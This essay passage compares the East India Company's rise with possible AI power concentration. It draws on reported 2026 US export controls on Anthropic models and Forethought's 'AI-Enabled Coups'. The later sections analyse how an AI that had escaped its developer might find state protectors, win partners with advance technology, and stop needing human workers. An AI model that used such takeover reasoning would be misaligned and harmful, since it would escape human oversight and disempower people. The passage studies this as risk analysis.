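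Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but considered the bypass minor. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a clear and fair process set out in law. The administration blamed the company. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official said Anthropic's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

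Parliament had no such control over the Company in Hastings's day and could not even get him removed, whereas the US government got its way in about five hours. The government has since finished its scheme for examining new models but has not published it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the scheme as voluntary in name only.

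The June order is good evidence that a government can stop an AI company from selling its best products, at least if the company obeys the law. It is weaker evidence about the company's power as a whole. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models, and the company was selling them again within three weeks. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* instead treats Anthropic's ability to prevail in disputes with the government as a sign of how indispensable its technology has become. But Anthropic's quick compliance in June suggests that the government was still much the stronger party.

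A government may use its control over a company to loosen restraints rather than impose them. In DT Next, Dalrymple describes how the Pentagon ordered Anthropic the previous winter to allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused because it would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Dalrymple contrasts this with 1773, when Parliament intervened to limit the Company's violence.

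None of this evidence is much use for understanding an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes. The Commerce Department could write to Anthropic because Anthropic had an address, customers and something to lose in court. A system that had left its developer would also have lost the protection of the developer's government, and would need another protector. Shulman suggested to Patel that states lagging behind in AI might take it in. The French lost India partly because help from home stopped coming, so an AI in this position might need its new partners more than the Company ever needed any single nawab.

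### Years instead of decades

The Company took 61 years to get from Plassey to the end of the last Maratha war. Roy's estimates imply that its revenue grew by about 3.4 per cent a year between the late 1760s and the 1790s. By comparison, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. It argues that if AI soon does the work of AI researchers, a company could go from ordinary size to hegemony in less than four years.

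The Company's rise does not fit this theory, which treats speed as decisive because would-be hegemons such as Napoleon failed when their expansion slowed and their enemies had time to combine. The Company's neighbours had decades to combine against it, but their coalitions shrank. Slow growth gave the Company time to recover from defeats and deal with its rivals separately. A threatened state therefore gains from delay only if it uses the time to build alliances, and judging by India, it may fight its neighbours instead.

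Speed would also change what the partners stood to lose, since the losses would fall on them rather than on their grandsons. Take the invented alliance that adds 2 to a ruler's yearly income for 35 years and then costs his family 10 a year for ever, which he should accept only if he discounts later income by more than about 5 per cent a year. Now suppose that the good years last only 3. Gains and losses are then equal when

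(1 + *r*)³ = 6

where *r* is the yearly discount. This gives an *r* of about 82 per cent. Hardly anyone is that impatient, so a partner who saw what was coming would refuse.

But this calculation requires the ruler to foresee the outcome. A ruler in 1800 could study more than forty years of the Company's conduct, while a government dealing with a fast-moving AI might have only a few months. The calculation also assumes that refusing leaves his position unchanged. If he expects a rival to accept the same offer and use it against him, he may prefer three good years to none.

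An AI would find it harder than the Company did to earn trust quickly. Oak and Swamy trace Indian rulers' trust in the Company to an Act of Parliament, but no law would guarantee the promises of an AI that had broken away from its makers. The AI could still win partners by giving them technology in advance, as Shulman suggested, but a partner who already had the technology would also be free to break the deal.

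### Partners who are no longer needed

The Company always depended on Indians. They filled the ranks of its army, grew the crops it taxed and kept its accounts. This gave them some power over it even when it had few rivals left. In 1806, for example, the mutiny at Vellore forced it to withdraw its new dress rules for sepoys.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI could remove this kind of check. The paper is about a small group of people who use AI to seize a state, rather than an AI acting for itself. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society. Leaders also have to win over human helpers and keep them loyal. If AI systems could do all these jobs and were loyal to one leader, he would need no supporters to take power. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve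 nothing, and he could later replace any supporters he did have.

*Extreme power concentration*, another LessWrong post, makes the same point in economic terms. Holding power used to require many people, including soldiers who could refuse an order and officials who could delay it. If machines can replace workers, power passes to whoever owns the machines, and far fewer people own capital than are able to work.

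The fate of the Company's partners makes this argument more worrying. The Company dropped partners such as the Jagat Seths and the kings of Awadh when it no longer needed them, but it always had to replace them with other people and offer those people something. An AI, or a leader with a loyal AI workforce, might eventually no longer have to offer anyone anything.

This would make the Company a guide mainly to the early part of such a takeover, when people's help would matter most because the AI still lacked workers and computers of its own. That part might also be short. As Shulman told Patel, an AI that could make each of its allies more capable would need fewer of them.

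Forethought says its scenario depends on AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and does not expect full automation overnight. Governments and armies would probably replace some workers years before others. During those years, those still employed could refuse to help, as sepoys and bankers sometimes did. But their bargaining power might not last, since the sepoys lost much of theirs once they had helped the Company beat its rivals.
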